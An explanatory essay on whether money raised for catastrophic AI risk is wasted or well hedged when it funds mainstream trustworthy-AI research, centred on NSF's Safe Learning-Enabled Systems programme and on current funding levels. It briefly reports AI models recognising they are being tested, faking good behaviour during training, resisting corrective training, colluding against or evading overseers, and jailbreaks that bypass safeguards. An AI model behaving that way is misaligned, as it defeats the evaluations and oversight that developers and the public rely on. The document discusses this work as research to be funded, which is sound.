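# Is it harmful or a sensible hedge when money for catastrophic AI risk funds mainstream trustworthy-AI research?

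## What is the dispute about?

Foundations, companies and governments fund some research on artificial intelligence (AI) because they fear a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Part of that money reaches researchers who work on more ordinary problems, such as whether a lending program treats applicants fairly or whether a diagnostic tool works outside the hospital that built it. People who worry about AI disagree over whether this is a waste or a sensible precaution.

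Suppose a funder with $10 million for reducing catastrophic risk must choose between two applications. One team wants to find ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The other wants to keep a medical classifier, a program that sorts scans into "fracture" and "no fracture", reliable on patients unlike those in its training data. Ten million dollars is a large sum in this field. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical safety research from the foundation now named Coefficient Giving, had a budget of roughly $40 million and typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million.

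Classifiers can perform worse on data from outside the setting where they were developed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies that tested imaging systems on both their developers' own data and data from elsewhere. The loss in performance was usually small. But in a group of older trauma patients, one neck-fracture detector still caught about 86% of fractures while its false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per hundred patients without a fracture. That study had only fifty patients with fractures and fifty without, so the exact size of the increase deserves little weight. Funding can also help reduce the problem. Another team in the review added synthetic lesions to its training scans and raised its detector's score on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

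The supervision problem is called *scalable oversight*. Developers train language models partly on human judgments of their answers, which works because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. That stops being true once a model knows much more than its judges. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes one proposed remedy, called debate, in which a second system, often a copy of the first, argues against the first one's answer and a human judges whether the answer holds up. Researchers can test such schemes today in a subject where the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good work out of the model, and the expert marks the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading developer using such a protocol in production. The oversight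 grant may therefore achieve nothing, although it addresses catastrophic risk directly, while the classifier grant has a measurable benefit but no obvious bearing on that risk.

### Two kinds of research

*Frontier-risk research* is research with the stated aim of preventing catastrophes from the most capable AI systems, whether through misalignment (a system pursuing goals that its developers or users did not intend), loss of control or large-scale misuse. *Mainstream trustworthy-AI research* tries to make AI systems of any capability reliable, robust, fair, private and explainable. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, lists much the same qualities, plus security and accountability. *Diffusion* is the spread of frontier-risk money into mainstream research, whether or not anyone intends it.

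Many topics belong to both. An obvious example is robustness, which means performing steadily on unfamiliar or hostile inputs. The fracture detector failed under distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the cases a system meets later. Distribution shift is also near the centre of *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, because a model can behave well in training and steer toward something else once conditions change. But these are different kinds of failure. The detector made mistakes, while Open Philanthropy was especially keen on finding inputs that make a model do something *competent* and goal-directed that its developers had clearly tried to prevent. Schmidt Sciences lists how to tell such behaviour from plain error as an open question, so we can't assume that fixing these errors also fixes misalignment.

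Interpretability, the study of how a model gets from input to output, has a similar split. Older methods highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result, which a radiologist may find useful. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct the computation inside the model. Open Philanthropy hoped to use readings of a model's internal activity to detect when it was taking subtly harmful actions.

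Both sides need evaluations that predict behaviour outside the laboratory, but a frontier model, unlike a fracture detector, may recognise that it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, saw one of Anthropic's Claude models do this so much that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

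Other topics in the two fields barely overlap. Research on whether AI systems could collude against their overseers or fake good behaviour during training is of little use to a hospital, and work on discrimination in lending is, on its face, of little use to someone worried about losing control of a superhuman system.

The label "trustworthy" is a poor guide to what kind of research is being funded. NIST applies it to AI of every sort, while Schmidt Sciences uses it for grants of up to $5 million on understanding, predicting and controlling risks from frontier AI. Casper and colleagues include "trustworthy" development alongside control of highly capable systems in a single agenda, but they exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars, and presumably the classifier too. Searching grant titles for "trustworthy" will therefore give an inaccurate measure of diffusion.

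### Why the boundary is contested

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think people define the field of AI safety incorrectly. They propose the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This includes work on both biased hiring software and human extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the definition excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, because that is not naturally a question about harm. It also excludes some research on explaining a decision to the person it went against, where the aim is to give that person understanding and perhaps grounds for a challenge.

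Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that many researchers would agree with this definition but not follow it in practice. Some people treat the field as concerned mainly with catastrophes from future systems, which the two call the Catastrophic Conception, and so treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. Others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, with that discipline's methods for identifying hazards and estimating risks. This Engineering Conception excludes philosophical work on whether capable agents would seek power, as well as proposals to license large models.

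Their argument against the Catastrophic Conception is partly about explanation. Most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and its central questions look "largely agnostic" about the kind of risk. A language model, for example, produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contains. The rest is practical. They compare a research community that ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent with one that counts only catastrophic harm, and conclude that the first would prevent more harm. They also complain of gatekeeping, because if two teams ran similar experiments, only the team that already believed in the catastrophic framing would present its results as safety work. They advise funders to be open to research that makes no claim about catastrophe.

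The practical comparison shows only that a community that ranks work by the harm it prevents will prevent more harm, provided it can do the ranking. It leaves open where efforts against catastrophe would rank, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer only a suspicion that those efforts will not turn out to have more merit than other work. The meaning of "AI safety" also doesn't oblige a donor to fund everything the term covers. Someone can accept that fracture detectors fully count as AI safety and still have raised the $10 million for something else.

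The point about agnostic methods is stronger, since diffusion does little harm if the same methods serve both purposes. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini grant that lessons from present systems help with future ones only if the two are similar enough, and that how plausible this is varies from case to case. A funder's choice between two applications therefore depends mostly on how plausible the similarity is in each.

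Neither camp can claim the word "safe" on historical grounds. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from safety engineering, where "safe" commonly means free from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. It traces how the term expanded to include systemic injustice and, separately, existential risk, and takes no position on whether the expansion is progress. By the older definition, a medical device that misreads injured patients is the most traditional safety problem in the discussion.

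### Who holds which view

Critics made a brief case against diffusion in January 2022 on a forum for effective altruists, who try to direct money to wherever it does the most good. Murphy (2022), in *Action*, had asked readers to help persuade the US National Science Foundation to fund AI safety. A commenter writing as Larks feared that the grants would go largely to academics in related fields who could reframe their existing research as safety, "thereby diluting the field". Another, Habryka, thought the foundation's involvement would probably do more harm than good, and had talked to several people who took government money and seemed to regret it every time. Murphy replied that a reasonable chance of more good research was worth some wasted money.

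Both critics believed that donors already had more money than they could spend well. "Diffusion is harmful" therefore covers two complaints, which need different evidence. The complaint about waste holds only if money is scarce, so that a dollar spent on fracture detectors is taken from something better. The complaint about dilution would hold even if money were unlimited, because it is about how a field's standards and incentives change once loosely related work carries its name.

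Generalists want a broad base of research, largely because they doubt that a small group can pick the right few problems. Transformer's magazine article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a close-knit field where "research coalesces around a few small clusters" and outsiders seldom check the work. It cites the rush into mechanistic interpretability, which Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called misguided and attributed partly to the sentiments of grantmakers. The magazine's primary funder is Coefficient Giving, so the criticism comes from a publication with ties to the field. These concerns are a better argument for outside scrutiny, and perhaps for more university funding, than for funding the classifier. A funder can also diversify within frontier-risk research. Open Philanthropy's call listed 21 research areas, and two scenarios of dangerous misalignment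 shaped the selection. Whether wider spending also works as a hedge, paying off where the main bet fails, is a separate question.

Optimists have a simpler argument for funding the medical classifier. They think catastrophe is unlikely, so money for preventing it mostly buys nothing, while unreliable systems do harm now. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this position when they describe AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread. Such optimists do not need to show that medical robustness helps with superhuman systems, because they object to the fund's purpose.

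AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, has a different objection. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously but hold that the schools of thought behind the catastrophic framing already receive "outsized resources". They argue that the probabilities used come from expert opinion rather than observed frequencies. When even a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by all the people who might ever live, the result outweighs every present concern. In their view, this calculation looks neutral but leaves out dignity and rights, which cannot be quantified. They also argue that the framing suits AI companies because distant risks do not threaten current revenue.

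Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research focused on alignment, but they give no total for accountability work to compare it with, so the figure cannot show that alignment's share is too large. The expected number of deaths is also large without counting future generations, since a 1% chance of killing everyone now alive comes to about eighty million expected deaths. They are right that the probabilities are guesses, but this applies equally to the optimists' low estimates.

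Diffusion would also probably not satisfy them. AlgorithmWatch's work includes assessing effects on fundamental rights and investigating the conditions of workers who train AI. *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a letter in *Science*, likewise describes the prevailing technical agenda as inadequate and calls for a sociotechnical one, which would study AI together with the people and institutions around it. A grant for a more robust classifier could easily fund more of the technical work they find insufficient.

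### Facts, probabilities and three terms

Much of the disagreement is about facts that could in principle be checked. People disagree about how much money moves from frontier-risk budgets to mainstream projects, and whether that money is scarce or good frontier-risk projects get funded anyway. They also disagree about how much of the mainstream work carries over to the most capable systems, and whether broad funding brings people into frontier-risk research or pays them to continue their existing work. Another question is whether any harm follows, for instance because developers can point to easy work and call it safety.

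The probability of catastrophe is a separate question. Two people could agree on all of those facts and still disagree about the $10 million because one puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 20% and the other at one in ten thousand. People who agree about the danger can also disagree about the funding. Murphy and Larks both wanted AI safety research to succeed and didn't dispute how likely disaster was, but they argued about grant reviewers and the supply of money.

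Three terms help distinguish these questions. The *marginal dollar* is the next dollar spent, given what all funders already spend. Oversight may matter far more than medical imaging, but the next dollar spent on oversight may still do little if every competent team already has a grant.

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the money or the researcher without the grant. If a health ministry would have paid for the classifier anyway, the safety funder has only saved the ministry money. Larks reasoned this way about the National Science Foundation, arguing that existing donors could already pay for all the strong proposals, so the new money would add little good work.

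The *transfer rate* is the reduction in catastrophic risk per dollar of mainstream research, divided by the reduction per dollar of frontier-risk research. For example, at a rate of 0.1, $10 million for the classifier reduces catastrophic risk as much as $1 million for oversight. At a rate of 1, the two are equally effective per dollar. The rate could exceed 1 if oversight research had no good use for more money, and it would fall below zero if the mainstream project made catastrophe more likely. The rate varies by project and over time, so an interpretability grant and a fairness audit could have very different rates even though both count as mainstream. It also leaves out the classifier's benefits to patients. An optimist sees those benefits as the reason to fund the classifier, while a donor who raised the money to prevent extinction sees them as a welcome side effect.

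## How much frontier-risk money has gone to mainstream projects?

Nobody has audited AI safety funders as a group, so no reliable total exists. The best-documented case is Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme of the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme and filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF then chose mostly projects on robots, vehicles, power grids and general learning methods. Few were about language models, which most frontier-risk researchers now study.

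The sum is only about 1.5% of the $336 million that Müller and Spielkamp cited for Open Philanthropy's alignment-focused research. The case is useful because anyone can compare the donor's stated purpose with the public list of funded projects.

### What NSF asked for

NSF ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Open Philanthropy's grant money. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), described plans to spend $20 million over two rounds, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. Teams could apply for up to $800,000 over three years or, for larger projects, up to $1.5 million over four.

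A "learning-enabled system" is any system with a machine-learning component. Applicants had to state in plain English what safety meant for their whole system, list the assumptions about its surroundings under which it would be safe, and propose a way to check. A drone team, for example, might propose to show that its aircraft stays inside a given region as long as the wind stays below a given speed. NSF accepted careful experimental evidence as well as proof. Proposals for the larger projects had to include experiments on an actual system, or NSF would return them without review.

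Parts of the call come close to frontier-risk research. NSF's list of failures to prevent included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is nearly a definition of misalignment. NSF invited work on reverse-engineering the internal logic of trained models to find behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, and it wanted methods that would apply to state-of-the-art systems. But it also named healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines as areas where safety mattered. Both the fracture-detector team and the oversight team could have applied, though the oversight team would have found it harder to say exactly what it guaranteed.

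NSF excluded projects that applied existing machine-learning methods without attending to safety, and projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which on a plain reading ruled out much of the work on jailbreaks, the prompts that users write to bypass a language model's safeguards. This was a significant omission for a programme partly funded by frontier-risk money, because someone who fears that a model will help a terrorist build a weapon would regard jailbreaks as a central problem.

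### What NSF funded

NSF announced 11 first-round projects, worth $10.9 million in total. The table sorts them by the kind of system each one studies, based on NSF's public summaries.

| Subject | First-round projects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Generative models | Theory of generative AI safety (Harvard); safety constraints on models that generate sequences (UCLA, Illinois) | 2 |
| Robots, vehicles or power grids | Safety supervisor for robots (Princeton); power systems in rare events (Virginia Tech, Berkeley); autonomous systems facing unknown obstacles (Illinois, South Carolina); stress tests for self-driving software (Virginia); safety assessment of autonomous systems (Nebraska, Augusta) | 5 |
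| Learning methods with no single application | Detecting unfamiliar data (Wisconsin); safe distributional reinforcement learning (Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State); reinforcement learning from specifications (Pennsylvania); trading off safety against data collection (Pennsylvania, Berkeley) | 4 |

Two of the summaries did not make clear which machines the researchers had in mind, but their universities' own accounts did. In Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, the hazards are collisions with other vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians. Illinois MechSE, the university's mechanical engineering department, connects its project with self-driving cars and aeroplanes. That team is developing a version of Simplex, an older engineering design that switches from a high-performing but unproven controller to a simpler, trusted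 one when danger approaches.

The Virginia project is a good example of mainstream safety research. Its researchers generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software so it doesn't fail the same way again. Two of the projects in the last row use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, so a better method could in principle carry over to them. But the reinforcement-learning project that Pennsylvania leads is probably closer to the robotics work, since one of its investigators later gave a talk about it with "vision-based robot learners" in the title.

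Medicine, criminal justice and finance were all in the call, but none of the 11 summaries is about any of them. Fairness appears once, as one of several hoped-for benefits of the UCLA and Illinois project. The money mostly paid for engineering, so there is little support here for the complaint that money for catastrophic AI risk pays for fairness research.

A stricter test counts only projects with the stated aim of preventing catastrophe. Judging by their summaries, there are none. The Harvard project comes closest, with "Near and Long Term" in its title and a plan for mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. At a 2025 meeting of grantees, its speaker talked about the impossibility of strong watermarking (hidden marks in AI output that nobody can remove). This is a real result about generative models, but it is only remotely connected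 to loss of control.

NSF gave no amounts for individual projects, so counting projects could mislead if the generative ones were unusually large. Award sizes did vary: Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reports that Pennsylvania's two projects fell into different size classes. But no award could exceed $1.5 million, so the two generative projects received at most $3 million of the $10.9 million, leaving at least $7.9 million, or 72%, for the other nine.

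Identifying the second-round awards takes some inference. The agenda for the grantee meeting, ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, lists 21 short talks by the programme's investigators. Twelve of the speakers match first-round projects, so the other nine presumably won second-round awards. *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle*, the page of a project led by Xi Peng of the University of Delaware, adds a tenth that isn't among the first 11. There may be more, since the short talks also leave out Princeton's first-round project.

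Sorted in the same way, the ten look much like the first group:

- One is about language models (Illinois).
- Four are about physical machines. Two of these concern self-driving vehicles (Purdue, Delaware), one a robot that helps older people live at home (New Hampshire), and one the control of autonomous systems generally (Cornell and Georgia Tech).
- Five have no single physical application. Their subjects are learning rewards and policies with guarantees, graph neural networks, systems of several agents, matching an agent's behaviour to human norms, and the long-term safety of people and AI systems interacting.

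Six of these ten classifications are based on the title of a talk, which may differ from what the award was for. A more generous reader could also reclassify two of them, because learning what people want and keeping an agent from surprising them are old themes in alignment research, even when the agent is a household robot.

The evidence is better for three of the awards. CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled physical systems, lists October 2024 as the Purdue project's start date. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports that the language-model award was worth $800,000. Its two investigators, Han Zhao and Tong Zhang, planned automatic measures of whether a model recognises unfamiliar situations, answers similar questions consistently and avoids false or misleading statements. Their examples were a patient given a wrong diagnosis and a news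 article that misinforms its readers. One of their three goals has "alignment" in its name, but these are mainstream reliability problems that have little to do with catastrophe.

The third is the Cornell and Georgia Tech project, which CPS-VO also dates to October 2024. Its CPS-VO abstract, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, includes a 31-word sentence about the limits of fixed test sets from NSF's call, with one word changed. It isn't improper for applicants to use a funder's language, but an outsider can learn more from this abstract about what NSF wanted to hear than about how the grant changed the team's research.

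### Drift or design?

The funding was broad from the start, so "drift" fits badly if it means that money ended up somewhere its donors never intended. Open Philanthropy described its own grant as support for foundational research on guaranteeing the safety of machine-learning systems. It did not restrict this to the most capable systems, and its logo was on a call that named hospitals and courts.

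The donors did not choose the mix of projects, however. NSF managed the peer review and made the awards, while Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could only observe and read the proposals and unsigned reviews. Reviewers applied NSF's two standing criteria, intellectual merit and broader benefit to society. They also judged the system's components, the rationale for its safety, the safety plan and the plan for validating it. None of these criteria measured how far a project would reduce the risk of catastrophe, which was the donors' main concern.

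The demand for a precise safety property probably favoured engineers as well. Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, already has the concept of a *safe set*, the states a system is allowed to be in. For a small drone, it might include every position in which the drone isn't touching the ceiling. Engineers then try to prove that a system that starts inside the set never leaves it. Nobody has an equally precise definition of a safe chatbot answer. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from the grantee meeting that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, acknowledges that safety is "less well-defined" for chatbots and clinical advice. It also notes that most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, computer-controlled physical systems or formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs.

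According to the same report, concern about robotics and control was the "catalyst" for the programme, which would make the outcome look even more deliberate. But this is a recollection from a meeting of grantees two years later, and the original call gave robots no priority over medicine or finance. It seems better evidence of who won the grants than of what Open Philanthropy intended.

Timing could also help explain why so few of the projects are about language models, but the terms of the call, or the set of people who read NSF calls, probably mattered more. ChatGPT was only six months old at the first deadline, and research groups need time to change direction. By the second deadline they had had more than a year, yet only one of the ten probable second-round projects is about language models. NSF keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether language-model researchers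 didn't apply or were rejected. Open Philanthropy had access to the reviews and presumably knows.

The forum commenter Larks was about right that NSF's money would go largely to academics in neighbouring fields. It is much harder to check whether these academics relabelled their existing research, as Larks also feared, because that would require comparing each team's work before and after the award, or finding out what happened to the teams that NSF turned down.

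The organisers of the 2025 meeting themselves seem to have thought the group was too narrow. They invited specialists in language models and machine-learning theory to "broaden the scope" of the programme's discussions, according to the ASSET Center. One of the four working groups covered attacks and defences, including jailbreaks, which the 2023 call had apparently excluded.

### What the $5 million bought

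Open Philanthropy's grant was a quarter of the planned $20 million. Nobody can trace it to particular projects, because NSF pooled the money and told every awardee to acknowledge the partners' support. There are at least three ways to describe what the grant paid for, and they give quite different answers.

One way to count is to assign the philanthropists a quarter of every award. If all 21 known or probable projects were the same size, about $700,000 of the philanthropists' $5 million went to work on generative models and $4.3 million to everything else. By the stricter test of stated aims, probably the whole $5 million went to mainstream research. This method is the natural one for adding up diffusion across funders, but it doesn't measure what the grant changed.

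Suppose instead that NSF would have run a $15 million programme on its own. First-round awards averaged about $1 million, so the grant would have paid for roughly five extra projects, the ones reviewers ranked lowest among those funded, regardless of topic. The $5 million of frontier-risk money would then have bought $5 million of mostly mainstream research, and the donors would have lost out unless that research had a transfer rate of 1 or more.

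The grant looks best if NSF would not have started the programme without partners, because then $5 million of private money drew in $15 million of public money. If that public money would otherwise have funded nothing that reduces catastrophic risk, the donors broke even at a transfer rate of 0.25, since $20 million at that rate is worth $5 million of frontier-risk research. More generally, if the grant drew in *L* million dollars of such public money, the break-even transfer rate is 5/(5 + *L*), which is 0.5 when *L* is 5.

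No public document shows which of these happened. In 2022, Murphy urged readers to press NSF to fund AI safety, which suggests that the agency wasn't already committed to doing so on this scale. That is weak evidence that the partnership had some effect. A partnership could also have benefits that don't appear in a list of projects. NSF wanted to create a community of researchers, required grantees to budget for annual meetings and agreed to pass their progress reports to the philanthropists. If Open Philanthropy mainly wanted to get a government agency interested in the subject, it may have cared less about which projects were chosen.

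### Later programmes

Despite its "trustworthy AI" label, the programme Schmidt Sciences opened in 2026 has narrower selection criteria than the NSF programme had. Applicants must argue plausibly that success would meaningfully reduce risks from frontier systems. The NSF programme had no such requirement, and the fracture-detector team would struggle to meet it. For grants above $1 million, Schmidt Sciences also gives priority to projects that are demonstrably a primary focus for the lead investigator, which should discourage professors from relabelling side projects.

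Its research agenda has three aims. The first is to explain and forecast misalignment in frontier systems, and the second is to develop tests and remedies that still work when conditions change. The third covers both oversight of systems that outperform their supervisors and the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. The kind of engineer that NSF funded could still qualify, because the agenda lists control theory among the fields that have faced similar problems. But that engineer would have to apply the ideas to a frontier system rather than just improve a drone.

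AI Forge, by contrast, covers topics from frontier-risk research, but for a different purpose. NSF and DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed it to advance AI for national security. Its three subjects are interpretability, adversarial robustness (which NSF had excluded in 2023) and AI control. Safety researchers usually take "control" to mean preventing harm even from a model that is trying to evade its overseers. NSF wants systems that are more reliable, understandable to their operators and secure in "contested environments". Both agencies also expect the research to help industry and government adopt AI faster, which is unlikely to be the first priority of someone worried about extinction.

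A forum of companies, universities and government bodies will choose and fund AI Forge's projects, and universities will lead the research. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request for information. Nobody raised this money to prevent a catastrophe, so it doesn't count as frontier-risk money going to mainstream projects. AI Forge still matters to private donors deciding what to fund next, because the government may now pay for some interpretability and control research that philanthropists used to support.

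The Alignment Project, an international coalition of funders led by the UK AI Security Institute, is closer to Schmidt Sciences in its aims. Its Canadian partner is CIFAR, a research organisation supported by governments and private donors. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that will each receive $165,000 for a year, with a possible second year. One uses game theory to look for guarantees against misaligned behaviour among several AI agents. Another studies whether corrective training can be trusted when a model resists it or only appears to be aligned. A third adapts the statistics of rare events to estimate language-model failure rates that are too low for ordinary testing to detect.

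The fourth uses simulated data from particle physics to study how AI systems learn and what changes as they grow. This is basic science, and its value for preventing a catastrophe is about as hard to judge as that of the NSF projects on learning methods. The rare-event project also has much in common with the NSF programme, which listed "tail risks" (unlikely but severe failures) among its concerns. The main difference is that the Canadian team will study language models.

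Comparing these programmes with NSF's is a little unfair because, apart from the four Canadian projects, it compares what they plan to fund with what NSF actually funded. NSF's call for proposals also had passages that a frontier-risk researcher could have written. Someone who read only those passages in February 2023 would have expected NSF to fund more work on the internal logic of large models, and less on cars, than it did.

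## Is money for catastrophic-risk research still scarce?

A mainstream grant wastes frontier-risk money only if that money had a better use. In 2017 it almost certainly did. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety that year, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. A $10 million grant for the fracture detector would have exceeded the whole field's budget. In 2026 the largest funder alone expects to commit over $1 billion.

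*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, February 2017) estimates that spending was $1.75 million in 2014, nearly all of it at two institutes, and $6.56 million in 2016. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called this "a very loose guess". These figures cover only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. They leave out mainstream computer scientists who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, so anyone who thinks much of that work transfers to catastrophic risk would put the relevant total much higher.

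According to the 2017 estimate, slow hiring at new research centres would hold back spending, so cash was not the only constraint even then. By 2022, the forum critics Larks and Habryka thought money was plentiful.

### How much there is now

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building. It was on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

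None of these totals is a figure for technical research. The foundation doesn't give a separate total for field-building, which includes training programmes, events and career advice. Two of the 2026 grants it names are clearly technical: $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control. Another $10 million, partly for research and partly for recruitment, will help start an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress and economics of AI, will get $68 million over three years. Its data may be useful to people who fear a catastrophe, but collecting it isn't research on preventing one.

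The Resolution grant is the foundation's largest ever for AI safety, and four times the budget of its 2025 call for technical proposals. According to Resolution, the base grant is $108 million, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

A commitment like this may cover several years, whereas AI Impacts tried to count money in the year it was spent, so comparing $9 million with $1 billion exaggerates the growth. A more cautious comparison counts only the Resolution and Redwood grants as technical research and assumes that the two organisations take three years to spend them. That is still about $77 million a year, more than eight times what the whole field received in 2017.

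The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has also paid out much less than it has promised. By late September 2026 it had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the grantmaking platform Manifund. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as model safety. By November it had still not published a list of those grants.

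Manifund lists expected 2026 giving for 13 funders, totaling about $1.85 billion. Some of that is double counted, because funders give to one another, and several entries are targets or guesses. But some funders have had more to give than they planned for. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, estimated that its main 2026 round would distribute $14–28 million, and it recommended $63 million. Habryka launched a funding platform in July 2026 with $15–25 million expected for its first round, and it now expects to grant about $45 million.

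### Money that can move and money that cannot

Private donors can usually move their money to another project, or even another cause. Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funder, also pays for global health. The two organisations have announced a further $3.5 billion for programmes chosen by the charity evaluator GiveWell, including $2 billion for malaria (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). If they turned down an AI grant, the money might go to preventing malaria rather than to another AI project. A fund that accepts donations only for catastrophic risk couldn't redirect the money to malaria.

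Private funding is limited too. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding projects that Good Ventures chooses not to support, which leaves them open to other funders. Such projects can be short of money even when the field as a whole is well funded.

Governments usually approve money for a particular purpose, so officials can't freely redirect it to whichever project would most reduce catastrophic risk. AI Forge, the US national-security programme, is offering one-year awards of about $1.5 million in its second cycle, and only American universities can apply. If AI Forge did not exist, its budget would be more likely to go to other defence or computing research than to Resolution. The same is probably true of the public money in NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

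Earmarking can also protect frontier-risk research. The Alignment Project, the British-led fund, is reserved for work on keeping AI systems under human control, so a project on hospital classifiers would not be eligible. UK AISI, the government institute that runs it, announced the first 60 grants and £12 million in new funding, which brought the total to £27 million. Some of this money is private. OpenAI pledged $7.5 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, and other companies and philanthropists have also contributed.

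Gifts of computing are even more restricted. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year for leading academic laboratories, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that the support comes as computing capacity rather than grant payments. A laboratory can therefore use it to run more experiments but not to hire people to design them.

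### Grantmakers, researchers and computing

Many people inside the large funders now say that cash is not the main constraint. Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient Giving, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the field is short of people who can find projects, judge them and recruit founders for new ones. He expected a new grantmaker at his organization to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

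His post was a job advertisement, which is a reason to be a little wary of it. 80,000 Hours reports hearing the same claim from other major funders, but it discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main source of money. On the other hand, a foundation that wanted to look effective would be unlikely to announce that it can't spend its budget.

Commenters on the post raised better objections. One, a former temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, named five organisations that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use, including the evaluation groups Apollo Research and METR. He asked why these groups were not fully funded if it was that easy to find good uses for money.

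Muehlhauser gave several possible reasons, and they have different implications for diffusion:

- The organisation may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from anyone else is scarcer. Diverting another donor's dollar then does more damage than diverting one of Coefficient's.
- It may be able to do some good with the money, but less than the foundation requires per dollar. This is ordinary diminishing returns, and it reduces the cost of diversion without removing it.
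- It may be waiting for a grantmaker to review its request, or may have found new uses for money since the last review. In that case a donor who skipped the review could help immediately.

Another commenter estimated that with perhaps 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety and 50 full-time grantmakers, each grantmaker has only 28 people to cover, which doesn't sound like much. A Coefficient employee replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio was the wrong measure, because much of the job is creating new organisations. This is a fair answer for new organisations but less convincing for renewals, some of which the employee agreed were very quick.

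A third suggestion was to investigate grants less thoroughly, and the foundation has partly done so. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The mathematicians' institute got its money 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution waited six weeks for $160 million. The foundation still says staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. But a few very large grants can use up a budget without taking much staff time, so a shortage of grantmakers probably hurts small and unfamiliar projects more than it limits total spending.

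Small projects can also be short of money. A 2026 funding round by grantmaking.ai, an initiative within Manifund, attracted 581 applications for $1 million. Manifund reports that reviewers endorsed 91 of them and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Some may have found funding elsewhere, and an endorsement in a quick round isn't proof of quality. Still, these cases cast doubt on the claim that every good project already has a funder.

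The other commonly cited shortage is of experienced researchers. Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and part of Resolution's grant carries a condition that reflects the risk that hiring might fail. Money affects this shortage, though. Resolution plans to pay well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, but admits it can't match the shares that leading AI companies give employees. Higher salaries may attract people who would otherwise have joined those companies, but the field gains much less if the salaries mostly attract people from other safety groups.

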